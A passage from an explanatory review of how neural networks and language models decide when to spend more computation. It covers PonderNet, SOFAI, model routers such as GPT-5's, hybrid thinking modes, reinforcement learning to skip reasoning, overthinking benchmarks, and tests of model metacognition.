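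When the network predicted the next character in Wikipedia text, it took more steps at spaces, commas and full stops, where a new word or clause was about to begin, although the extra steps hardly improved accuracy. It took no extra steps on random ID numbers, even though its predictions were very uncertain there. This is what the rule requires, because extra steps don't help to predict a random digit. A switch that responded only to uncertainty, as in De Neys's formula, would have wasted steps on them.

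DeepMind's PonderNet treats stopping as a matter of chance. In the design by Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, the network outputs λₙ at each step, the probability of stopping now if it has not stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly step n is

pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁)

If λ is always 0.5, the network stops at the first step half the time, at the second a quarter of the time and at the third an eighth of the time. Training minimises

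Σ pₙ × errorₙ + β × KL(p, prior)

The first term is the average error over the possible stopping points. KL measures how far the stopping probabilities are from a prior, a distribution whose average number of steps the designer chooses. β sets the weight of this penalty. PonderNet therefore penalizes departures from a typical number of steps, whereas Graves penalized every step. Moskovitz and colleagues similarly penalize departures from a default policy.

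This made training much less sensitive to the designer's choice. With a prior of ten steps, the network learned to use about three steps for the odd-or-even problem, and it failed only when the prior was about one step. After training on lists of up to 48 numbers, it was almost perfect on lists of 49 to 96, where Graves's method did no better than chance. It took about five steps on these longer lists, nearly twice as many as on lists of the lengths used in training. On bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of simple question about short texts, a transformer with PonderNet solved all 20 in 1,658 steps, while a similar transformer with Graves's method needed 10,161.

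PonderNet was less reliable when *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) later tested it on binary addition problems unlike those in training. Its accuracy was lower and varied more between runs than that of a network that learned when to stop by reinforcement learning. PonderNet often put almost all the probability on one stopping point, even though its training included a term meant to prevent this. A network in that state no longer tries other stopping points, so it can't learn whether they would be better.

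*Learning to Ponder* (2025) applied the idea to language models. A small controller network reads the language model's internal state. At each step, the system adds a vector that pushes the state towards more deliberate reasoning, much as Venhoff and colleagues did with their category vectors. Each push is smaller than the last, which limits how far the state can drift. The controller stops the steps when its confidence is high enough or the budget runs out.

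### Controllers that inspect a quick answer

Francesca Rossi of IBM and her colleagues made the controller a separate component in an architecture called SOFAI ("Slow and Fast AI"), whereas a halting unit is part of the network it controls. Fast solvers propose an answer from past experience, and slow solvers search or reason step by step, but only when the controller calls them. The controller is metacognitive, meaning it monitors and directs the system's own processing. It keeps records of each solver's past decisions, rewards and running times.

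Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, described how the controller makes its decision in two stages. In the first, it accepts the fast answer if time or memory is short, or if the fast solver is confident enough given what is at stake. Otherwise it goes on to a more careful comparison and calls the slow solver if

expected reward (slow) − expected reward (fast answer) > expected cost (slow)

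This is Russell and Wefald's rule with estimates taken from past records. Deciding whether to think can itself take thought, which leads to a regress. The first stage also limits this regress, because the system makes the careful comparison only if a quick check does not settle the matter.

The group tested SOFAI on finding a path across a nine-by-nine grid. The system lost 4 points for every move and 50 for breaking a constraint (such as entering a forbidden cell), and gained 10 for reaching the goal. The controller chose a solver for each move. The fast solver picked the move that had worked best so far. The slow solver was a psychological model of human choice in which attention shifts back and forth between reaching the goal and respecting the constraints.

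In *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), the controller accepts the fast solver's move immediately if the system has made more than 200 moves from that cell before, the current path is going about as well as usual, and the fast solver's confidence is above 0.4. If any of these tests fails, the controller divides the slow solver's expected extra reward by its expected cost and compares the result with another threshold. The experiments set this threshold to zero, and dividing by a positive cost cannot change whether a number is above zero. The controller therefore called the slow solver whenever it expected any gain and enough time remained, without really weighing the gain against the cost.

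In 2025 Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues published fuller results in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*. The table gives averages over ten grids, with 500 paths on each, for a fast solver that makes a random move a quarter of the time.

| System | Time per path | Reward | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 1.3 ms | −453 | 12.2 |
| Slow solver alone | 235.8 ms | −208 | 11.5 |
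| SOFAI | 69.6 ms | −122 | 9.4 |

SOFAI earned more than either solver alone and took less than a third of the slow solver's time. In the 2022 experiments, the slow solver made most of the moves at first, but after about 450 paths the fast solver was making more of them, because it had learned from the paths the slow solver had found. If the fast solver moved completely at random, SOFAI kept relying on the slow one and did about as well as the slow solver alone. Raising the system's aversion to risk from its lowest to its highest setting increased the slow solver's share of the moves from 22% to 34% and reduced broken constraints per path from 1.75 to 0.94.

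In these results, switching beat both available solvers, but the task may not have needed two. The slow solver used tables of move values that a reinforcement learning program had computed in advance. Looking up the best move in such a table is fast, and in the 2022 experiments an agent trained by reinforcement learning performed about as well as SOFAI.

SOFAI has a good way of finding out when it should have used its slow solver. When idle, it solves past problems again with the slow solver alone and compares the results with its original ones. If the slow solver does better, the controller becomes more likely to call it.

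The group also applied the architecture to planning problems. In *Fast and Slow Planning*, Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023) report that it solved a wider range of problems than leading planning programs, with an acceptable balance between time and accuracy.

In the language-model version, SOFAI-LM, the fast solver is an ordinary language model and the slow solver is a reasoning model. Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, used models with eight billion weights for both. They tested them on colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour, and on repairing faulty programs. The controller checks the fast model's answer, sends back a description of any errors and has it try again, up to 15 times. If the fast model still fails or stops improving, the controller calls the reasoning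 model.

| Task | SOFAI-LM | Reasoning model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring networks of 25 points | 42% | 2% |
| Repairing Python programs | 70% | 37% |
| Repairing C++ programs | 73% | 40% |

The controller in these experiments can check whether an answer is right. For colouring, a program counts the connections whose two ends have different colours. For repairs, it runs the code on a website's hidden tests and reports the latest failed test. So the fast model got many attempts, with feedback on its errors, while the reasoning model got one attempt and no feedback. A fairer comparison would give the reasoning model the same feedback. On colouring, the reasoning model can't have added much as a fallback, since it solved only 2% of the problems alone.

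The results do show the value of a quick check. Checking a colouring takes one look at each connection, while finding one may take a long search. The controller can use such a check to test the fast answer, so it doesn't need to estimate whether that answer is right. Most questions people ask a language model have no such check.

A controller can look for signs of trouble to decide when to switch from fast to slow. In the navigation system by Zhong and colleagues, a small network hands over to GPT-4o if the agent keeps returning to the same place or has travelled too far, or if a separate network, trained on successful and failed journeys, predicts that this one will fail. The small network also hands over whenever it is about to stop, so that GPT-4o can check whether the agent has arrived. After a handover, GPT-4o may start again from the beginning, and the small network never regains control.

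All three triggers detect that the fast network is failing, which is only half of what the rule requires. The slow model may fail on the same journey. If GPT-4o would also get lost in the building, the agent gains nothing by switching and has to run the slower model for every remaining step.

### Routing questions to different models

A system that inspects a fast answer before deciding whether to use a slow model has to produce a fast answer every time. Suppose a fast answer takes 1 unit of computation, a slow one takes 20, and one question in five needs the slow model. Trying the fast model first takes an average of 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 units. A router that sends each question straight to the right model would take 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8. So a router saves little when fast answers take little computation, and it has to decide without seeing any answer. Its main advantage is that users with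 hard questions do not wait for a failed first attempt.

The router also has to be fast. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, recommends models that output a decision, such as which of five tools to use, in a single pass. He says they take 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision, compared with 500 milliseconds to five seconds for a language model that writes text. He calls these models System 1 and all text-writing language models System 2, so the "fast" model in most routing systems would be System 2 in his terms.

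The best-known router came with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* describes a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them in real time. The router bases its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer will need tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continuously trained it on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

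William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that people had been combining models in this way since around 2018. But the GPT-5 router chose models for hundreds of millions of people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the day after the launch that the router had broken for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. Users also complained that the routing was opaque and unreliable. Within days OpenAI added manual settings, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported that Altman thought most people would still want Auto.

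One change to the router followed the rule of using a slow model only when the gain justifies the wait. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the router had been sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those in which a user showed acute distress, to reasoning models. In October 2025 OpenAI updated the fast model and found that it now handled these parts just as well, so the router began sending them there instead.

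In December 2025 OpenAI turned off automatic switching for users of its free and cheapest paid plans, who then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected reasoning themselves. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, but had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. Users apparently preferred speed. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to saving money, and both reasons may have mattered.

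This episode shows a weakness in training a switch on what users like. Users notice the wait, but they often can't see its benefit, because a wrong answer that sounds right is as satisfying as a correct one. Their preferences will therefore undervalue thinking on questions where a quick answer is plausible but wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught its users that faster answers are often worse. The router's third signal, measured correctness, could offset the problem, but only on questions where someone can check the answer.

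OpenAI continued to reduce thinking time in January 2026, when it shortened two of its reasoning model's settings because users preferred faster responses. It shortened one of them again in February. It also shortened a third setting, Extended, by mistake and then restored it. In March, according to *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), the main menu for Plus and higher plans offered Instant, Thinking and, depending on the plan, Pro, and automatic switching became an option in a settings menu.

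### One model with a switch

A single model can have both a fast and a slow mode. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, could answer directly or write a chain of thought first. Anthropic compared this with people using one brain for both quick responses and deep reflection. Users could turn extended thinking on or off, and developers could also set a budget, the maximum number of tokens the model could use for thinking. In this design, the person decides in advance whether a question is worth the wait.

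Alibaba's Qwen3, from April 2025, worked similarly and came with a published account of its training. Alibaba trained the model to reason, then fine-tuned it on a mix of examples with and without a chain of thought. An instruction in the prompt set which kind the model produced, and in direct mode the answer began with an empty chain of thought. Its reasoning budget was cruder, because the software cut off the reasoning at the limit and inserted a sentence saying that time was short and the model had to answer now. Alibaba had not trained the model for such interruptions, but it could usually still go on to answer.

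Qwen gave up this design three months later. In July 2025 the team announced that, after discussions with its users, it would train separate direct and reasoning models to get the best quality from each. The new direct version of its largest model solved 70% of the problems from the 2025 AIME, while the old hybrid had solved 25% with thinking off. This gain does not show that the two modes had been interfering with each other, because the new model had more training, and direct models of this kind often work through a problem at length in the answer itself.

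Other companies were moving in the opposite direction at the time. In August 2025 DeepSeek merged its separate direct and reasoning models into one, DeepSeek-V3.1. Alibaba reversed its own decision in February 2026 with Qwen3.5, which thinks by default but has a setting that turns thinking off. Combining the modes in one set of weights therefore seems to be a practical choice that depends on a company's training methods and costs, with no general reason against it.

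### Training a model to skip its own reasoning

A switch set by the user has no way of knowing that a question is harder than it looks. Since 2025 researchers have used reinforcement learning to make the model itself choose. A typical reward is

reward = correct − α × length

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, length is the number of tokens, and α is the price of a token. This is Graves's loss with τ applied to words instead of steps, and it has the same weakness.

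In the earlier example with the 10-cent questions, thinking raised the chance of a right answer by 0.05 on easy questions and by 0.40 on hard ones, which made up a fifth of the total. If a chain of thought takes 2,000 tokens and α is 0.0001, the penalty for thinking is 0.2, so the model should think only about the hard questions. But if the model cannot yet tell easy questions from hard ones, the average gain from thinking is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.12. This is less than the penalty, so reinforcement learning pushes the model towards answering everything directly.

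| Cost of thinking | Best policy if the model can spot hard questions | Best policy if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Always think | Always think |
| 0.10 | Think about hard questions | Always think |
| 0.20 | Think about hard questions | Never think |
| 0.50 | Never think | Never think |

A penalty on thinking can make a model almost stop thinking even when the penalty is much smaller than the gain from thinking on hard questions. This collapse tends to last, because training then contains almost no examples in which thinking helped, so the model doesn't learn to recognise the questions that need it.

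A fixed penalty per token also discourages the model from working through the hardest problems, even if it could solve them. At 0.0001 per token, any solution longer than 10,000 tokens loses more reward than a right answer earns, so the model would do better to guess. Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, from January 2025, avoided this by comparing each attempt only with other attempts at the same problem. The shortest gained 0.5 and the longest lost 0.5, but wrong answers could never earn the bonus. Moonshot also started training without the length term, because penalizing length early slowed learning. But this comparison doesn't reflect how much computation thinking uses, since it favours the shorter of two right answers even if the difference is trivial.

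AdaptThink, which researchers at Tsinghua University published in May 2025, deals with the collapse more directly. It starts from a reasoning model and defines a direct answer as one in which the chain of thought ends before it begins. Each attempt is worth

correct + δ (if the answer is direct) − baseline

The baseline is the original model's measured success rate on that problem with thinking. The bonus δ makes a direct answer preferable whenever thinking would raise the chance of success by less than δ. If δ is 0.05, for instance, the model should think only when doing so makes it at least five percentage points more likely to be right.

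The Tsinghua group also had the opposite problem to a collapse. A reasoning model almost never skips its chain of thought, so it would never learn from ordinary training that direct answers sometimes suffice. The group forced half of all training attempts to be direct and half to include thinking, and corrected the calculation for this. On three sets of maths problems, the method shortened a seven-billion-weight model's answers by 53% and raised its accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. But δ is the same however long the model thinks, so it does nothing to shorten a chain of thought that has already started.

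Thinkless, published the same month by a group at the National University of Singapore, has the model begin each answer with a marker for either a short or a long response. The model first learns both styles by imitating a concise model and a reasoning model, and then learns by reinforcement when to use each. A correct short answer receives a higher reward than a correct long one. The group found that ordinary reinforcement learning did not work well because the marker, a single token in a response of perhaps thousands, had too little influence on the weight changes. They therefore calculated the marker's update separately from the update for the rest of the answer. On standard maths tests, Thinkless used long reasoning 50% to 90% less often.

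Both methods need problems with checkable answers, because the reward depends on whether the answer is right. In both, the model chooses between fast and slow only once, after reading the question, as a router does. If it starts a short answer and the question turns out to be harder than it seemed, it cannot switch to the slow mode.

### Letting the model decide as it goes

OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, a programming model from September 2025, removed that limitation. It has no router, and according to OpenAI's Alexander Embiricos, it can determine five minutes into a task that it needs another hour. When OpenAI ranked its employees' requests by the number of tokens the model produced, GPT-5-Codex used 94% fewer tokens than GPT-5 on the bottom 10% and spent about twice as long on the top 10%. Adjusting the effort during a task comes closer to the rule than choosing once at the start, because the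 model can use what it has found so far to estimate whether continuing is worthwhile.

Other companies also moved the decision into the model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, replaced a token budget with a choice of thinking levels and did not let users turn thinking off entirely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model chooses when and how much to think. Developers set an effort level instead of a budget, and at lower levels the model skips thinking on simpler questions.

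An effort level is a sensible way to divide the decision between the person and the model. The person knows how much the answer matters and how long they can wait, while the model can better judge how hard the question is. In the reward above, the person sets the penalty α and the model estimates the gain from thinking longer. A model could be trained to do this by using a different α for each level and naming the level in the prompt, though the leading companies have published little about how they do it.

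When OpenAI described the GPT-5 router, it said it planned to merge the fast and slow models into one. Its *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 suggest that it has largely done so. Users on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans get GPT-6 Sol with reasoning settings from Instant to Extra High, while a Pro setting uses a different model, GPT-6 Astra. Free users and subscribers to the cheaper Go plan get GPT-6 Luna.

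GPT-6 can also begin its answer while it is still thinking or using tools, and add what it finds later. In every method above, thinking delays the answer, but here the user can read a quick answer without waiting for the slow one. The slow one still takes extra computation. This arrangement is closer to Sloman's parallel account of human thinking than to the default-interventionist one, and it shares the parallel account's difficulty. If the later findings contradict the opening lines, the model has to correct an answer that the user may already have read.

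The amount of thinking is now also tied to the choice of model. In October 2026 OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Terra to its tools for office work and programming. Some subscribers found that a preset which had used GPT-6.1 Sol with light reasoning now used Terra with medium reasoning. A system that can vary both the model and the amount of thinking has more than two modes to choose from, and each additional option makes the choice harder. Milli and colleagues expected this difficulty to keep the number of systems small.

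## How can we test whether a machine knows when to think?

A language model that answers 2 + 2 at once but reasons step by step about 17 × 24 seems to know when to think. It may be monitoring its own state and detecting that it has no reliable answer to the second question, or it may only be responding to a surface cue, such as the length of the numbers. Both explanations predict the same behaviour on most questions, so a test needs questions on which their predictions differ. The bat-and-ball problem looks easy but misleads many people, while the trivial questions that Gema and colleagues disguised as famous puzzles look hard. A model that relies on surface cues is likely to answer the bat-and-ball problem too quickly and to reason unnecessarily about the disguised questions.

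A machine can also choose badly by either method, so we have to test whether it chooses better than chance before we test how it chooses.

### Better than chance

Suppose a model's fast mode answers 70% of questions correctly with 200 tokens on average, and its slow mode answers 90% correctly with 5,000. Choosing between the modes at random with equal probability would average 80% accuracy and 2,600 tokens. A switch that scores 86% with the same average number of tokens closes (86 − 80) / (90 − 80) = 60% of the gap between random choice and slow mode. The switch scores 16 points higher than fast mode, but random choice would already score 10 points higher.

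| Policy | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 70% | 200 |
| Random, half and half | 80% | 2,600 |
| Switch under test | 86% | 2,600 |
| Always slow | 90% | 5,000 |
| Perfect switch | 90% | 1,160 |

The last row assumes that slow mode solves everything fast mode does, so slow mode helps on only 20% of the questions. A perfect switch uses it only for those, for an average of 0.2 × 5,000 + 0.8 × 200 = 1,160 tokens per question. The rest get fast answers, including the 10% that neither mode can solve. A random mix that used as many tokens would score only 74%.

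The assumption that slow mode solves every question solved by fast mode often fails, because reasoning sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. If 5% of all the questions were solvable only in fast mode, a perfect switch would reach 95% accuracy at 1,400 tokens, exceeding slow mode's 90%.

The best score a switch could achieve is also hard to define when a model's answers vary from run to run. If two modes each have an independent 50% chance of solving a question, at least one will succeed 75% of the time, but a switch that has to pick a mode in advance can't do better than 50%. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, calculated the size of this gap for a choice among 11 open models, using 30 stored answers per model to each question. Crediting a perfect switch whenever any model was right overstated what it could achieve by 0.4 points on school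 maths, 3.5 on competition maths and 5.1 on graduate-level science, assuming that the models' answers vary independently.

Published comparisons often leave out random choice as a baseline. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested switching between thinking and non-thinking modes in six models that have both, on five tests of maths, science and programming. In one method, the model acts as its own router, rating a question's difficulty before answering it in the corresponding mode. The paper's fixed baselines were always thinking and never thinking. The table compares the router, in percentage points, with a random mix of the two modes that uses the same number of tokens, calculated from the paper's averages.

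| Model | Gain from always thinking over never thinking | Router's lead over a random mix |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | −6.9 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −1.5 | +2.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | +11.9 | −0.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | +24.5 | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +1.6 | +4.3 |

The router did no better than chance on the two models that gained most from thinking, where good choices would have helped most. It did slightly better than chance on the other models, but that may be partly noise, since one of the five tests has only 30 questions and counts as much as each of the others.

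Another method, a prompt that tells the model to choose its own effort, beat the random mix by about 6 points on gpt-oss-20B and 5 on Seed-OSS-36B. However, both models can also think for an intermediate length, so the prompt may have worked by making them think moderately about every question, without choosing which ones needed more thought.

A model can reason in detail at the right places without choosing them itself. *MixReasoning* (2025) describes a program that monitors the probabilities of a model's tokens and switches the model from concise to detailed reasoning when the model's confidence drops. Switching at random positions, or when confidence was high, worked substantially worse, so the gain came from putting the detailed reasoning in the right places.

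### Choosing by surface cues

A switch can beat chance just by recognising the type of question. In Ning and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-9B, thinking helped on two of the five tests (competition maths and graduate-level science) and hurt on the other three. A rule of thinking only on those two tests would have averaged 56.0% with about 10,100 tokens, while the router averaged 54.0% with 14,300. This rule was chosen with hindsight, but it treats every question within a test alike.

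Routers that choose among different models seem to have the same limit. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports average scores on one benchmark of 48.8% for choosing a model at random, 68.0% for the best single model and about 72% for the best routers. Picking the best model for each dataset in hindsight would have scored 73.1%, so the routers did no better than a rule based only on which dataset a question comes from. Counting a question as correct if any of the models answered it correctly gives 91.6%, but part of that is the luck that Chen describes.

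*LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models and more than 400,000 examples, found that most routing methods perform about equally well. Several recent ones, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) directly tested how surface cues affect routers. The routers sent questions about writing, role-play and general science to a weaker model. When the researchers added words from mathematics or programming, the routers sent the questions to the stronger model in 98% of cases. A switch that monitored the model's chance of success should not react this way unless the added words made the questions harder.

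### Too much thinking and too little

Average scores can hide whether a model thinks too much about easy questions or too little about hard ones, so *OptimalThinkingBench* measures the two mistakes separately in 33 models. It has about 1,460 easy questions, such as how long a one-metre steel rod is in centimetres, and includes most of them only if a model answered them correctly in all eight attempts. The hard questions are competition maths and 11 kinds of puzzle on which a small model that thinks beat a far larger one that doesn't.

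On the easy questions, a right answer earns full credit if the model uses no thinking tokens. It loses a tenth of that credit for every 100 thinking tokens, so it earns nothing at 1,000 tokens or more. If a is the adjusted score on the easy questions and b is accuracy on the hard ones, the overall score is 2ab / (a + b), which is low unless both are high.

| Model | Easy: accuracy | Easy: thinking tokens | Easy: adjusted score | Hard: accuracy | Overall |
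|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.5% | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0% | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1% | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9% | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 98.3% | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5% | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 96.9% | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9% | 31.7 |

Thinking raised Qwen3-235B's score by 36.6 points on the hard part of the benchmark but by only 1.4 points on the easy part, using about 1,600 tokens a question. OpenAI's o3 had the best overall score of the 33 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The benchmark exposes wasted thinking well, but it can't show how a model avoids it, because the easy and hard parts look so different. For example, a model could do well without monitoring itself if it thought about every maze and never about a question on steel rods.

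*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines a question's difficulty as the least reasoning a model needs to answer it correctly. It calls reasoning beyond that point verbose overthinking if the model keeps the right answer, and harmful overthinking if the model abandons it. A higher overthinking ratio can come with a smaller loss of accuracy. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, the ratio was highest (79%) on MATH500, competition problems that current models find fairly easy, but overthinking lowered accuracy there by only 1.8 points. On graduate-level science questions, the ratio was 61% and the loss was 17.0 points.

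Too little thinking is harder to define, because the hardest questions are not always the ones most worth thinking about. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the length of reasoning matters most on questions that a model solves in only some attempts. Training that rewarded short answers made a small Qwen model think less about questions of every difficulty. On most of the hardest questions, its accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, since it had been failing them anyway. A benchmark that rewards more thinking on harder questions would therefore penalise a model for giving up where thinking is useless, even though giving up there is correct under Russell and Wefald's rule.

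Most benchmarks also give every question its own token budget, so thinking longer about one doesn't leave fewer tokens for the next. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead tested seven models on exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths problems, with one token budget per exam. The models could see how many points each problem was worth and could skip problems or take them in any order. One version assigned points at random so that a problem's value didn't depend on its difficulty. The table shows how the number of tokens a model used on a problem correlated with the problem's position, difficulty and value (1 is a perfect positive correlation, 0 is none and −1 is a perfect negative correlation).

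| Feature of the problem | 5 problems | 10 problems | 20 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Greater difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Higher point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

The models largely worked through the problems in the order given and ran short of tokens towards the end. DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on 4.5 problems in the 10-problem exams and only 4.7 in the 20-problem exams. Point values hardly affected how the models divided their tokens. Instructions to plan made them spread their tokens over more problems, but did not make them favor the more valuable ones.

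Extra effort on hard questions is weak evidence of good judgment. The models spent more tokens on harder problems, but less consistently as tokens became scarcer, and difficulty had little effect on which problem they started first. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* interprets this as a reaction, in which a model that has started a hard problem keeps going without having decided in advance that the problem deserves the effort. The measurement is approximate because the researchers assigned each stretch of reasoning to whichever problem the model had last mentioned by number.

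### Can a model predict its own success?

A model that monitors itself should have information that outsiders lack, which philosophers call privileged access. A person knows they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while others have to infer it. We can test a model for privileged access by checking whether it predicts its own success better than another model that sees only the question.

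A model's internal state can help predict whether its answer will be right before it writes anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal states of models with 7 to 70 billion weights after the models had read a question but before they began to answer. Probes trained on these states with trivia questions predicted whether the answer would be right, on other knowledge tests as well as trivia, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. A switch between fast and slow processing could use this information before the model answers, even though the models don't fully express it.

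But a probe may only be detecting that a question is obscure, and another model's internal states would show that just as well. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested this with five families of models and found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own correctness.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argued that agreement between models can hide the advantage of probing a model's own states. Their three main models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. If Gemma's states contain a private signal that Gemma will fail, that signal also predicts Llama's failure most of the time, so a probe on Gemma can predict Llama's failures well without access to Llama. Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those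 where one model was right and the other wrong.

On these questions, a model's own internal states predicted its success better than another model's did in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%, but they had no advantage in maths. This makes sense if the private signal comes from memory, since each model has memorised different facts. The lack of advantage in maths is a problem for switches based on self-monitoring, because maths is where thinking helps most, and another model that reads the question may judge its difficulty just as well.

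These experiments also don't test whether a model can predict when thinking would help, which it would need to do to switch modes well. A model may be able to predict that its quick answer will be wrong without having this ability. To test for it, researchers would have to measure the model's chance of success with and without thinking and have the model predict the difference.

Results on other kinds of self-prediction are mixed. Felix Binder and colleagues introduced the comparison in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained two models on the same facts about the first model's behaviour, and the first then predicted its own responses to new tasks better than the second did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the test to two models with eight billion weights each. Both learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, but neither predicted the effects on its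 own answers better than the other model did.

In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of their own past behaviour and predicted what they would do next. Their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.19, while those of Claude Sonnet 4, which read the same records as an outside analyst, correlated at 0.28. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls the evidence mixed on whether models have privileged access, meaning knowledge of themselves that outside observers lack. It cites a study by Song and colleagues in which models' judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, matched their own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities.

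### Answering or delegating

Asking models about themselves is risky, because they were trained on many human descriptions of doubt and confidence and can imitate them. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids this problem by adapting experiments in which animals can decline a difficult trial. In its Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on a set of earlier questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's total score. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it is likely to get wrong.

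Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so he could check whether it kept the ones it had answered correctly. He controlled statistically for surface cues, including subject, human ratings of difficulty, question length and the share of non-letter characters. For some models he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. If a model passes on questions just because they are hard for most people, that estimate should account for its choices.

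Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the remaining correlation between having been right and choosing to answer was often above zero but never more than 0.3. Newer models tended to do better. Correctness is a crude measure of confidence, since a model can be confidently wrong. Where possible, Ackerman also used entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spread its probability over the possible answers. The correlation between low entropy and choosing to answer reached almost 0.5 in the best model, which suggests that models have an internal signal of confidence and use part of it.

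Surface cues often influenced delegation as much as the model's own confidence did, and almost 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For instance, several models delegated factual questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at answering them.

The hardest standard in the game is for the team to score higher than either the model or its teammate alone, just as a useful switch has to beat both fixed modes. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team met this standard, by 5.4 points on graduate-level science and 8.6 on factual questions.

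The modest successes may have another explanation. A model may have learned in training which subjects it is bad at, and then recognise the subject without detecting anything about the particular question. Ackerman thinks this can't fully explain the results, because models of several families did as well on obscure facts that they were probably not trained to expect. The failures are also ambiguous. OpenAI's models almost always answered the question themselves, whatever the teammate's record, so a low score may reflect a habit from training rather than a missing signal. Models also changed their answers on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer themselves, so their confidence may have changed between the earlier test and the game.

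His other experiment, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman shows the model a question again and tells it that its previous answer, which it can't see, was wrong. If it can tell what it would have said, it should say something else. A model might also change its answer just because the prompt is different, so he subtracted how often it did so when told that its response had been lost in transmission. He also checked whether it was picking at random, choosing implausible options or adding noise. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers, on both sets of questions, in a way that none of these strategies explained. Even the best models changed them at most half as often as they should have.

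### Reporting and steering internal states

Neurofeedback experiments measure an internal signal directly, whereas the Delegate Game infers one from behaviour. In neuroscience, neurofeedback gives people a live score computed from their brain activity, and they learn to change it. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They chose a direction in a model's internal states, such as the one that best separates moral from immoral behaviour. For each sentence in a large set describing such behaviour, they measured how far the model's state lay along this direction and converted the result to a label of 0 or 1.

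The model read a series of labelled sentences (256 in the main control experiments) and then did one of three tasks. It had to predict the label of a new sentence (reporting), write a sentence that would produce a given label (explicit control), or shift its internal state towards a given label while processing a sentence the researchers supplied (implicit control).

Models became better at reporting their internal states as they saw more examples, and did best with the moral direction. Directions with no clear meaning were harder, and the models' reports were always much less accurate than the information in their states would have allowed. The models could also steer their states on purpose, and larger models did so more strongly. The effect was much smaller when the sentence was fixed, so most of the control came from the model's choice of words.

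Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues offer a simpler explanation in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026). If the sentences labelled 1 are all about helping people, a model can continue the pattern by writing another sentence about helping people, as could anyone who read the examples. Even the small effect with a fixed sentence may arise because the model was preparing to write something kind when the researchers replaced its words.

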